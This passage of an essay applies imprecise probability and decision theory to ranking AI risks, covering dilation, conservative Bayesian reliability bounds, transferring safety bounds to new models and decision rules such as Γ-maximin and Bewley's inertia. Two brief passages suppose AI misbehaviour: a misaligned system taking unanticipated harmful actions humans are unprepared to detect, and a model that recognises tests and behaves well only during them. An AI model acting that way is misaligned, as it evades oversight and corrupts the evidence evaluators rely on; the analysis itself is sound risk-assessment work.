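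Dilation can undo a ranking. Suppose that assessors agree, from records of similar models, that A has a 10% chance of a serious flaw and B a 15% chance. A's developer then runs a new automated scan on A. The scan flags half of all models, but nobody knows how its flags relate to flaws. It might flag every flawed model or none of them, so the probability that A is both flawed and flagged is anywhere from 0 to 10%. Dividing by the 50% chance of a flag gives:

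probability that A is flawed, after a flag = 0 to 20%

probability that A is flawed, after no flag = 0 to 20%

Before the scan, B was 5 percentage points more likely to be flawed under every admissible prior. Afterwards, the difference ranges from −5 to 15 points depending on the prior, so the pair is unranked whichever result the scan gave.

Dilation requires uncertainty about the direction of the relationship between the two events. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) shows that it can occur only if some distribution in the credal set makes the events independent. If the assessors agree that a flag never makes a flaw less likely, A's probability is 10–20% after a flag and 0–10% after a clean scan. B is then still riskier after a clean scan, and the pair is unranked only after a flag. A ranking also holds if the observation dilates only something the two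 options share. In the attack example, an intelligence report of unknown reliability might do this to t.

The choice of class matters too. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, show that under unrestricted contamination, an observation that is independent of an event under the base prior will dilate it for any ε above zero. Density-ratio classes are immune to dilation, and among classes built around a uniform distribution, they are the only ones that are. Wasserman and Seidenfeld conclude that the shape of the set, not its size, determines whether dilation occurs.

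This is awkward for anyone who believes that free information is always worth having. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention two researchers who found dilation in an expert system and suggested not collecting the information that caused it. A comment by the statistician Constantinos Goutis, printed with the paper, gives the better diagnosis that nobody knew how the two events were related to begin with, and the observation merely exposed that ignorance. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, likewise trace dilation to missing knowledge about how two quantities are related. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, explore whether a different updating rule, or a ban on credal sets that can dilate, would avoid the problem. A more practical remedy for the scan is to run it on models with known flaws and find out what a flag means.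 Until then, an assessor who wants to keep the old ranking has to defend the substantive claim that the scan is irrelevant to flaws.

### Are the bounds as arbitrary as a single prior?

Critics of credal sets ask why an assessor who cannot justify a prior of exactly 3% should be able to justify a range of exactly 1% to 10%. The problem is more serious for Isaac Levi's account of such ranges than for I. J. Good's. On Good's account, the range comes from imperfect access to a precise belief, so its bounds are provisional. As Wasserman and Seidenfeld note, more careful questioning can in principle narrow it. Levi's account also gives the range exact bounds, but questioning cannot narrow them because there is no more precise belief to find.

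Moving a bound always changes a published interval, but it changes a ranking only if the bound crosses the point where the ranking reverses. In the backdoor example, raising the upper limit on the probability of a backdoor from 2% to 5% doesn't change the ranking, but raising it to 6% does. An assessor who reports the breakdown point, 5.7%, doesn't have to choose a limit, and readers can compare that figure with their own estimate of the probability.

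The breakdown point is still somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on the base prior, the class and the worst case. The choice of units also affects how robust the ranking sounds. In the backdoor example, the ranking fails under 3.8% contamination, or when the odds of a backdoor are 3.1 times those in the base prior. The first figure makes the ranking sound fragile and the second makes it sound fairly sturdy, although both describe the same distribution. Assessors would do better to report the belief that overturns the ranking, here a 5.7% chance of a backdoor, alongside any summary number.

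### Why not average the priors?

Another response is to average the admissible priors and report a single number. An average ranks every pair of options, which helps someone who has to choose. It also cannot dilate, because a single precise distribution never does. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes a model that adds further levels of probability above the credal set, partly to address dilation too.

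When a ranking is robust, all the priors agree on it, and so does every weighted average of them. Averaging matters only when the priors disagree, and then the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose one expert thinks B is riskier by 0.02 and another thinks A is riskier by 0.03. A comes out riskier with equal weights, but B does if the first expert gets more than 60% of the weight. Good evidence about the experts' track records could justify particular weights, but forecasts of AI catastrophe have almost no track record.

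Averaging also makes the assessors look better informed than they are. Caprio and Seidenfeld say that a procedure causes constriction when it narrows the bounds on a probability. They show that choosing one distribution from a set, as averaging does, causes constriction without any new evidence. By contrast, they prove that if the assessor updates by Bayes' rule, no experiment with a finite number of outcomes can narrow the bounds under every outcome.

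Even the average depends on when the assessor takes it. The two colleagues described earlier had priors of 1% and 10% before a trial with a likelihood ratio of ten. If they average their priors and then update, they get 37%. If they update separately and then average with equal weights, they get 31%. The two answers agree only if the second average gives more weight to the colleague who found the trial's result less surprising. Few people who propose a simple average of expert opinion intend this adjustment.

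### Hazards that nobody has listed

A credal set covers only the outcomes that someone has described. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined, and they write total risk as the sum of the three. For a comparison this means:

total difference = difference from listed hazards + difference from unlisted hazards

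A ranking based on the listed hazards does not measure the second term. Contamination does not solve this, because q can move probability only among outcomes already in the model. An assessor can add an outcome called "something else", but then has to guess m for it, and the breakdown point will depend on that guess.

Unlisted hazards can change a ranking only if they add more risk to one option than to the other. If B is riskier than A by 0.02 on the listed hazards, the unlisted ones would have to add at least 0.02 more risk to A than to B to overturn the ranking. That is unlikely when comparing two versions of one model released to the same users, but quite possible when comparing a cyberattack hazard with a biological one.

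The effort that goes into listing hazards can be uneven as well. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, an analyst who does not search systematically notices an imaginable hazard with probability π, and so underestimates the expected loss by

(1 − π) × (events per year) × (average loss per event)

Suppose two models are equally dangerous, each with imaginable hazards that amount to 10 expected deaths a year. Analysts know the older model well and notice 80% of its hazards, but only 40% of the newer one's. They therefore estimate 8 deaths for the older model and 4 for the newer, and rank the older one as twice as risky. They could not discover the mistake by trying different priors over the listed hazards. Using the same scenarios for both models and spending equal time searching each for hazards would reduce the error, though Carpenter and colleagues caution that people who write scenarios tend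 to favour events that are dramatic, familiar or close to their own expertise.

They also point out that a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, may be more likely to take harmful actions that humans have not yet imagined, since humans are less prepared to detect them. If more capable systems are better at finding such actions, unlisted hazards will add more risk to the more capable of two models. A finding that the more capable model is riskier would then be more reliable than it appears from the listed hazards alone, while a finding that it is less risky, perhaps because its developer has added strong safeguards against known attacks, would be less reliable.

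## What a ranking can say about the level of risk

A robust ranking of two risks puts almost no limit on how large either one is. To bound the level, an assessor has to combine the ranking with other information, such as the failure rate of a tested system where that rate is fairly well known. Software engineers have worked out the mathematics for nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars, and the resulting bounds are often weaker than people would expect.

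### What follows from a bare ranking

Suppose an AI system has caused an accident and exactly one of three causes was responsible. Investigators agree that misuse is at least as likely as a software fault, and a software fault at least as likely as sabotage by the model. If the probabilities in that order are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the credal set contains every distribution with

p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ ≥ 0 and p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1

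This set is a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Every distribution in it is a weighted average of the corners, with weights p₁ − p₂, 2(p₂ − p₃) and 3p₃. Misuse can therefore have any probability from 1/3 to 1, a software fault from 0 to 1/2, and sabotage from 0 to 1/3. Miranda and Destercke, in *Extreme Points of the Credal Sets Generated by Comparative Probabilities*, prove that whenever the comparisons are between single outcomes, each corner divides the probability equally among a group of outcomes that includes everything ranked above any of its members.

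The lower limit of 1/3 holds only because the three probabilities sum to one. Before any accident has happened, there is a fourth possibility, that none will. If the ranking does not cover that outcome, the credal set gains a corner at which an accident has probability zero, and misuse can have any probability from 0 to 1. The ranking still implies that misuse accounts for at least a third of the total probability of an accident, whatever that total is. This could help a developer divide a safety budget, but it does not show whether the total is acceptable. A ranking of two models is weaker still, because both could cause accidents and their risks need not sum to a fixed total. Both risks could be close to zero, or both could be close to one.

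A comparison limits the level of risk when one side has a known probability. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe this year is less likely than ten heads in a row from a fair coin must put its probability below 1 in 1,024. Comparing one outcome with a group of others can also limit the level. If misuse is at least as likely as the other two causes together, its probability is at least 1/2. But Erreygers and Miranda show in *A study of the set of probability measures compatible with comparative judgements* that such judgements can be inconsistent with one another. If each of three causes were at least as likely as the other two together, each would need a probability of at least 1/2, and the total would be at least 3/2.

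The formal study of these judgements, called comparative probability, goes back to Bruno de Finetti in 1931 and Bernard Koopman in 1940, and Good, Savage and Walley developed it further. Much of it concerns which probability distributions fit a given set of comparisons. *Comparative Probability Orderings* calls a distribution compatible with an ordering if it never reverses a comparison. A compatible distribution can still turn a strict comparison into a tie, as the corner (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) does. The philosopher Konek points out that a comparison can be enough to justify a choice. For example, someone who wants fresh herbs has reason to go to the shop that is more likely to have them.

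Comparisons are not necessarily easier to make well than numerical estimates. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) cites overwhelming evidence that people's comparative judgements violate even basic axioms of probability. It also suggests that these judgements may be fairly stable, because a small random disturbance seldom reverses one. This stability may not be unique to non-numerical comparisons.

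### Transferring a bound from a tested baseline

An old system with a long operating record can play the part of the coin. Let X_A be the old system's failure rate, meaning the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let X_B be the new system's. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that X_A is no higher than some limit b, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old one. If both beliefs are true, X_B is no higher than b either. For X_B to exceed b, at least one of them must be false, so

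P(X_B > b) ≤ P(X_A > b) + P(X_B > X_A) = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

The assessor can therefore be at least 85% sure that the new system's failure rate is no higher than b. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) derive the general form in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. If the assessor has confidence c in the improvement and doubt α that the old system met the limit, then confidence that the new system meets it is at least c − α, or zero if α is larger than c. This bound does not assume that the two doubts are independent, and independence would raise the 85% only to 85.5%.

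If we know only how two systems rank, an upper limit on the baseline's risk applies to the new system only if the new system is no riskier. If the new system is riskier, only a lower limit carries over. Anthropic's "very low, but higher than for previous models" therefore cannot yield an upper limit for the new model unless someone also says how much higher, though a limit on the ratio would be enough. In the attack example, model B's risk was at most three times model A's, so an upper limit of one in a million for A would give an upper limit of three in a million for B.

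An assessor who is 85% sure that a system's failure rate is at most b may still have to allow for a much higher probability that it fails on its next demand. That probability is the expected value of the failure rate, and the other 15% of the assessor's belief could be in a system that always fails. If b is 0.001, the probability could be as high as 0.85 × 0.001 + 0.15 × 1, or about 15%, which is 150 times b.

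### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testing the new system reduces this figure quickly. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for calculating by how much, without asking the assessor for a complete prior. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, describe the steps:

1. Choose the quantity to bound, such as the expected failure rate after testing.
2. Write down how probable the test results are at each possible failure rate.
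3. State as mathematical constraints only those prior beliefs that the evidence supports.
4. Consider every prior that meets the constraints.
5. Find the one that gives the worst answer after updating on the tests, and report that answer.

The constraints in step 3 define a credal set, much as a contamination class does, but the assessor builds this set by combining separate beliefs instead of widening a base prior.

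Take the assessor who is 85% sure that the new system's failure rate is at most b, and suppose it then handles n demands without failing. At a failure rate of x, a clean run has probability (1 − x)ⁿ. The worst prior puts the 85% exactly at b and the remaining 15% at a single higher rate z, which gives

expected failure rate ≤ [0.85b(1 − b)ⁿ + 0.15z(1 − z)ⁿ] ÷ [0.85(1 − b)ⁿ + 0.15(1 − z)ⁿ]

with z chosen to make the right-hand side as large as possible. If z is too high, the clean run nearly rules it out, and if it is too low, it adds little risk. After ten clean demands the worst value is 9.7%, because a system that bad would still pass all ten about 36% of the time.

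The table gives the bound for b = 0.001 and 90% confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. The right-hand column uses an example from Littlewood and colleagues in which the assessor is more confident about the old system.

| Clean demands | Bound if 95% sure of the old system's limit | Bound if 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.1% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.106% | 0.104% |
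| 10,000 | 0.101% | 0.100% |

Ten clean demands achieve most of the possible reduction in the bound, because a system that nearly always fails is very unlikely to pass them all. But no number of clean demands can bring the bound below 0.1%. The stated beliefs allow the old system's failure rate to be exactly 0.1% and the new system to be exactly as good, and a clean run never completely rules that out.

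To get below this floor, the assessor has to say how likely it is that the old system is much better than its limit. Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who is 50% sure that the old system has no faults. Together with 90% confidence in the improvement, this implies at least a 40% chance that both systems are faultless, and the bound after 10,000 clean demands falls to about 0.004%. Believing that a system may have no faults can be reasonable for a simple program that shuts down a reactor, but it would be hard to defend for a large language model.

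Littlewood and colleagues prove that using everything known about an old system's failure rate as the prior for a new one is optimistic once testing starts, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about 0.001. After 100,000 demands without a failure, this prior gives the new system an expected rate of about 9 failures per million demands, while the worst case is about 26. The prior is optimistic because an improvement can turn a bad system into a mediocre one. The bad system would soon have failed in testing, whereas a mediocre one can get through a long run without failing.

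Finding the worst prior used to require a separate proof for each kind of problem. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for an assessor who divides the possible failure rates into intervals and states a probability for each. The worst prior puts each interval's probability at a single point, usually one of its ends, so a computer can find it by solving a few equations.

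In their calculations, specifying only part of the prior increases the testing required. With a uniform prior over all failure rates, a system must handle 4,602 demands without failure to support a 99% probability of handling the next 46. The requirement rises to 46,861 if the assessor specifies only the probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. If the system fails once during testing, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320 respectively. For some sets of partial beliefs, no amount of later success would be enough after a single failure.

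Salako and Muhammad also stress that no prior is pessimistic for every purpose. Under the uniform prior, the same 4,602 demands support three claims, about the next 46, 500 and 1,000 demands. The worst-case requirements for those claims are 46,861, 49,322 and 51,882, and each comes from a different prior. An assessor therefore cannot reuse one pessimistic prior throughout a safety case.

### Similar beliefs with very different consequences

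The result also depends on what an assessor means by "no worse". Salako and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven in city A and is about to enter city B. Its maker is 90% sure, for each city, that the rate of fatal accidents is at most one per ten billion miles, and 95% sure that B is no more dangerous for the car than A. The maker wants to show that the rate in B is below one per hundred million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers. If it ignores city A, 75.5 million fatality-free miles in B give 95% confidence that the rate is below that level.

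The next table keeps those miles in B fixed and adds fatality-free miles in A, using the formula that Salako and colleagues derive for the worst case.

| Fatality-free miles in city A | Confidence that the rate in city B is low enough |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% |
| 1 | 94.7% |
| 75.5 million | 96.0% |
| 460 million | 97.1% |
| 7.55 billion | 94.4% |
| 100 billion | 0.2% |

A single safe mile in A lowers confidence in B because the worst prior includes a 5% chance that the car always crashes in A but is very safe in B. The safe mile rules out that case, which had supported some of the belief that B is safe. At the other end of the table, the maker's 5% doubt about the comparison could be confined to the case where A is extremely safe. Each additional safe mile in A gives that case more weight, until it outweighs everything else.

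Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a prior, since experience gives no reason to think that a car that is superb in one city must be inadequate in another. But nothing the maker said excludes it. The maker could exclude it with a stronger statement, "however safe the car is in A, I am 95% sure that B is no worse", though few people would notice the difference in conversation. Under that belief, success in A does not change the maker's confidence in the comparison. After 100 billion safe miles in A, the maker could be about 95% sure of the claim about B before driving there. The weaker statement guarantees less than 0.1% confidence at that point.

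Which statement an assessor can make depends on the evidence for the improvement. Adding an independent safety monitor to a system supports the stronger statement, because the new system should fail only on demands where the old one would have failed too. Fixing known faults also supports it, although some fixes introduce new faults. A better development process supports only the weaker statement, because a better process occasionally produces a worse system. Putting a new filter on an existing AI model is similar to adding a monitor, while training a new model with better safety methods provides only the evidence of a better process.

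The strength of the belief in the comparison also matters. In the two-city example, raising that confidence to 80% would make no difference, because it would still be below the 90% confidence that the car meets its target in each city. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where practitioners had quantified such a belief, even though medical-device and railway regulators accept arguments of this kind.

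### Transferring a bound to a new AI model

Littlewood and colleagues apply their method to a replacement that does the same job in the same environment. A new AI model rarely fits that description, because people give a more capable model harder tasks, more access to other software and less supervision, so both the system and its environment change. A standard example of this problem in engineering is the guidance unit of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was reused on Ariane 5 because engineers mistakenly believed the new rocket would place no greater demands on it.

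More use can outweigh a lower failure rate. If a new model fails half as often per task but handles five times as many tasks, it has two and a half times as many failures in total. An assessor should therefore compare expected harm over a year, as the difference test does, and not only failures per task.

New abilities are a harder problem because the old model has no record on tasks it could not do. Suppose its failure rate of at most 0.001 carries over to 99% of the new model's work, but the rate on the other 1% could be as high as 0.1. The overall limit is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.002, which is double the old limit. Failures on the new tasks may also differ in severity. A model that can newly help to design a pathogen could pose most of its risk through a tiny fraction of its use, and a good record on everything else would not limit that risk. This is the main difficulty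 for any rule that lets a developer rely on an earlier assessment, such as the EU's provision for "similarly safe or safer" models.

Testing the new model can compensate only if the tests resemble real use and do not all succeed for the same reason. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that passing one test makes passing the next more likely. As clean results accumulate, the guaranteed confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first, so a system with a failure rate just above the limit would have an almost 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. Salako and Zhao mention unrepresentatively easy tests and faulty scoring as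 possible causes of this dependence. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them would produce the same pattern.

A developer can show that a new model is no worse than its predecessor and still have no useful upper limit on catastrophic risk, because nobody has established one for the predecessor. Three million independent uses without a failure give 95% confidence, in the classical sense, that the failure rate is below about one in a million. Collecting that much evidence is feasible for errors that show up in ordinary use, such as wrong answers or leaked personal data. But if each year counts as one trial, a year without a catastrophe gives 95% confidence only that the yearly probability is below 95%, and even 30 such years under unchanged conditions would lower that limit only to about 10%.

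## Making decisions from a partial ranking

With a partial ranking, a decision-maker can reject any option that is worse than another under every admissible prior. Several options usually remain, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer one of them to the rest. Manski (2024), in *Personalized Patient Care under Uncertainty*, similarly recommends that doctors first discard the treatments that are certainly worse and then choose among the others. Manski holds that no method of making that second choice is optimal and that there are "only various reasonable ways". These can lead to opposite decisions, so an assessor who reports a partial ranking has often left the most important choice to someone else.

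### Four rules for choosing from a credal set

Let E_p[i] be the expected payoff of option i under a distribution p in the credal set K, with higher payoffs being better. The four most common rules are:

- **Γ-maximin:** choose the option with the highest value of min over p in K of E_p[i]. (Γ, the Greek letter gamma, is a traditional symbol for a set of priors.)
- **Maximality:** reject any option that is worse than some other option on the difference test, and keep the rest.
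- **E-admissibility:** keep option i if, for at least one p in K, no other option has a higher expected payoff.
- **Interval dominance:** reject an option only if its whole range of expected payoffs lies below some other option's.

Γ-maximin normally picks a single option, while the other three rules produce a shortlist. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, stress that a shortlist of several options means there is too little information to choose between them, not that the decision-maker has chosen them all.

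Troffaes compares the rules using six bets on one coin, whose probability of heads, h, is between 28% and 70%. Bets 1 and 6 below appeared earlier as an example of overlapping ranges.

| Bet | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected payoff | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4h | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4h | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + h | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5h | 1.25 to 2.30 |
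| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 4.4h − 0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

Γ-maximin selects {5}, because 2.35 is the highest of the six lower limits. Interval dominance selects {1, 2, 3, 5, 6}. It rejects only bet 4, whose expected payoff is at most 2.30, less than the certain 2.35 that bet 5 pays. Maximality also rejects bet 6, because bet 1 is better at every admissible h, and selects {1, 2, 3, 5}. E-admissibility selects {1, 2, 3}, because bet 2 has the highest expected payoff if h is below 40%, bet 3 if h is between 40% and two thirds, and bet 1 if h is above two thirds.

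The results differ because the rules use different amounts of information. Γ-maximin uses only the lower end of each range. Interval dominance uses both ends but ignores that all six bets depend on the same coin. Maximality accounts for the shared coin but compares only two bets at a time, while E-admissibility compares each bet with all the others at once.

Bet 5 shows why that last difference matters. Bet 2 beats it when h is below about 41%, and bet 3 beats it when h is above 35%, so at every h at least one bet is better. But bet 5 survives maximality because no single bet beats it throughout the range. Troffaes points out that someone could choose bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with probability 80%. This mixture is worth 2.40 on average whether the coin lands heads or tails, so there seems to be no good reason to take bet 5. If the decision-maker can mix options, maximality and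 E-admissibility select the same ones, and Γ-maximin ranks the mixture above bet 5. There is an exception for credal sets that leave out their own boundary, such as "h is above 28%" instead of "h is at least 28%". Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that for these sets, comparing options in pairs can fail to find the options that are best under some distribution, even when mixtures are available.

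Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. They can disagree when a developer chooses among three or more safeguards, and mixing those safeguards may be impossible. A developer can apply one filter to 20% of its traffic and another to the rest, but publishing 20% of a model's weights would not have a fifth of the consequences of publishing them all.

As a credal set narrows, the shortlists from maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance can only lose options. Γ-maximin may instead switch to an option it previously passed over. If the lower limit on h rose from 28% to 36%, it would choose bet 3 instead of bet 5. It also selects bet 5 under complete ignorance, when h could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so someone who sees only the choice cannot tell how much evidence there was about the coin.

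### The status quo and the burden of proof

When different priors rank the options differently, people often leave things as they are. The economist Truman Bewley turned this habit into a formal rule in 1986. The published version, *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), drops the usual assumption that a person can compare any two options. Under the rule, a person prefers one option to another only if the ranking is robust, and abandons the status quo only for an option they prefer to it. Bewley calls the second part inertia.

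Inertia protects people from money pumps. Suppose someone can't rank options X, Y and Z. If they choose haphazardly, they might pay a little to swap X for Y, then Y for Z, then Z for X, ending where they began with less money. Someone who follows Bewley's rule swaps only when the new option is better under every prior, and no series of such swaps can lead back to the start. But Bewley writes that inertia "is not a consequence of rationality". It would be just as rational to leave the status quo for an option that can't be ranked against it.

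The rule also requires someone to specify the status quo. Suppose a developer wants to replace its current model. An attacker's serious attempt with the current model's help succeeds with probability 0.1. The new model is more capable but has stricter safeguards, and assessors can say only that the probability with its help is between 0.05 and 0.2. Attempts are equally likely with either model, so the new model's risk is between half and twice the current one's, and the two are unranked.

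A developer that treats releasing the new model as the default would release it unless someone shows that it is worse than the current one. A regulator that treats keeping the current model as the default would hold the new one back unless someone shows that it is better. The table applies both rules to three possible states of the evidence.

| Success probability with the new model | Release unless shown worse | Hold back unless shown better |
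|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.09 | Release | Release |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | Release | Hold back |
| 0.11 to 0.2 | Hold back | Hold back |

In the middle row, the developer and the regulator have the same credal set and both reason correctly, but they reach opposite decisions only because they disagree about who has the burden of proof. The wider the credal set, the more pairs are unranked and the more decisions depend on who has that burden. Since credal sets for catastrophic AI risk are very wide, a clause assigning the burden of proof may affect the decision more than any test result.

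The burden of proof also affects developers' incentive to test. Under "release unless shown worse", a developer who wants to release has little reason to run a test that might reveal a problem, whereas under "hold back unless shown better", the developer has to produce evidence. Ziosi and colleagues note that some rules, including European ones, require companies to give their reasons for deploying. This makes the reasoning visible, but a company could meet the requirement while using either of these decision rules.

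Holding back a new model also delays any benefits it would bring. Medicine has long faced this problem. When researchers compare a new drug with standard care, the convention is to adopt the drug only if its estimated effect is positive and statistically significant. In Northwestern University's *Imprecise findings in COVID-19 drug trials could steer clinicians away* (2020), Manski says this convention creates "a status quo bias" against new treatments. Small trials of a good drug often give imprecise results, so doctors may go on using a worse one. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that some decision rules keep the existing treatment whatever the data show.

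Manski's *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* argues that deference can also prevent a society from finding out whether an innovation works. His remedy is to give different people different treatments and adjust the shares as results come in. The closest equivalent in AI is a gradual release, or one limited to approved users. This works well for errors common enough to show up in a small trial. It reveals much less about catastrophes, which would be very unlikely to happen during the trial even if the full release were unacceptably dangerous. Also, a developer who has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them.

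Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, call a choice objectively rational if the decision-maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision-maker that it is wrong. In their model, a choice is objectively rational only if every prior supports it. Because people must eventually decide, Gilboa and colleagues complete the ranking with Γ-maximin. This requires an axiom they call Caution, under which the decision-maker takes a safe option over an uncertain one unless every prior makes the uncertain option at least as good. They acknowledge that Caution is demanding. Without it, a decision-maker can apply Γ-maximin to a smaller set of priors, or use just one prior, and still respect every robust ranking. On this account, an assessor can defend a robust ranking to anyone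 who accepts the credal set, but choosing between unranked options requires an attitude to uncertainty that others may reasonably not share.

### Choosing a safeguard and paying for it

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and that its yearly probability is between one in a million and one in a thousand. A developer is considering a safeguard that would certainly halve this probability. Having the safeguard is less risky than not having it under every prior, so the ranking is as robust as it could be. The expected saving is

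0.5 × (0.000001 to 0.001) × $100 billion = $50,000 to $50 million a year

If the safeguard costs $1 million a year, it is well worth its cost under some admissible priors and a waste of money under others. The break-even probability of a catastrophe is one in 50,000, since half of that multiplied by $100 billion is $1 million. The developer only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below one in 50,000, but the robust ranking doesn't help with that.

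Maximality and E-admissibility permit both choices at any price between $50,000 and $50 million. Other rules do select one. Minimax regret, for example, is based on how far each choice could fall short of the better one. The shortfall is at most $950,000 if the developer buys the safeguard and could be $49 million if it doesn't, so minimax regret favours buying. The next table shows the highest yearly price a developer would pay under three rules.

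| Rule | Highest price |
|---|---|
| Bewley's rule, if the safeguard is not yet in place | $50,000 |
| Minimax regret | about $25 million |
| Γ-maximin | $50 million |
| Bewley's rule, if the safeguard is already in place | $50 million |

The two figures for Bewley's rule differ by a factor of a thousand, although the safeguard and the evidence are the same. A developer who follows the rule would refuse to install the safeguard for $1 million a year, but would not remove it if a predecessor had installed it. Interval dominance does not solve this problem. Because the ranges of total cost with and without the safeguard overlap, it would keep a $60 million safeguard on the shortlist, even though no admissible prior puts the saving above $50 million.

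Γ-maximin's recommendation depends on what the developer counts. If the developer counts all expected losses, the worst case is $51 million with the safeguard and $100 million without it, so the rule favours buying. If the developer counts only the change that the purchase makes, buying could lose $950,000 and not buying changes nothing, so the rule favours not buying. Maximality gives the same result either way because it uses only the difference between the options.

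A different weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change which of the original options it selects, even if it does not select the new one. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* gives an example with investments. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, defends this behaviour, arguing that a robust choice should depend on what else is available. A developer who uses minimax regret should at least expect disputes about which options to include.

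A robust ranking is much more useful if the developer has already decided to buy one safeguard and is choosing between two at the same price. If one halves the risk and the other reduces it by 30%, the first is better at every admissible probability. The ranking settles the choice only if the better safeguard costs no more than the other. If it costs $100,000 a year more, the extra money is worth spending only if the probability of a catastrophe is above one in 200,000, and the developer is again uncertain which to buy.

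An auditor can also use a ranking to decide which model to test first. In the attack example, model B's risk was between 1.5 and 3 times model A's, whatever the probability of an attempt. If the auditor has time for only one model, and the audit would remove the same share of risk from either, the auditor should choose B. B is still the better choice if the audit would remove a larger share of A's risk, as long as that share is less than 1.5 times the share it would remove from B.

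A limit on risk is harder to handle. Suppose the safety policy in the $100 billion example requires the yearly probability of a catastrophe to be below one in 10,000. The safeguard reduces the range to between one in two million and one in 2,000, so the developer still cannot say whether the model meets the limit. For the model to meet it under every admissible prior, the safeguard would have to reduce the risk more than tenfold.

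### Elga's objection

The rules considered so far apply to one decision at a time. The philosopher Adam Elga argues that people with imprecise probabilities can make foolish series of decisions. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone whose probability of rain tomorrow is anywhere from 10% to 80%. This person will be offered two bets, one straight after the other, and knows this in advance:

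- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of $5. But the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and the expected value of bet B ranges from −$7.50 to $10. If the person considers each bet separately, maximality and E-admissibility allow them to refuse it, and Bewley's rule requires them to. The person may therefore refuse both and end up with nothing. Someone with a single precise probability would accept at least one, because bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, and bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person has precise, or "sharp", probabilities.

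Elga considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. The person could bet as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint of the range, but evidence too weak to justify a precise probability could hardly justify betting as if there were one. The person could narrow the range after each choice, so that refusing bet A makes rain seem more likely, but refusing a bet is not evidence about the weather. The person could also plan to accept bet B after refusing bet A. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money has no reason to keep to such a plan, since bet B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered bet A.

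The most popular reply is that the person should look ahead. In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) explains how this works with Γ-maximin. The table shows the lowest expected total from both bets.

| | Then accept bet B | Then refuse bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept bet A | $5 | −$5 |
| Refuse bet A | −$7.50 | $0 |

A person following Γ-maximin will accept bet B after accepting bet A, because $5 is better than −$5, but will refuse bet B after refusing bet A. If they know this beforehand, they are choosing between $5 and nothing, so they accept both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that Γ-maximin escapes the original argument.

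Looking ahead doesn't help with rules that produce a shortlist, because they permit either choice about bet B and the person cannot predict which they will make. Mahtani argues that anyone with imprecise probabilities will bet unstably, which would undermine every reply that relies on prediction. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers another rule that solves Elga's puzzle, but constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to solve. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of choices. Isaac Levi accepted that refusing both bets can be rational. In his view, nobody has to make two separate decisions as if the same probability applied to both.

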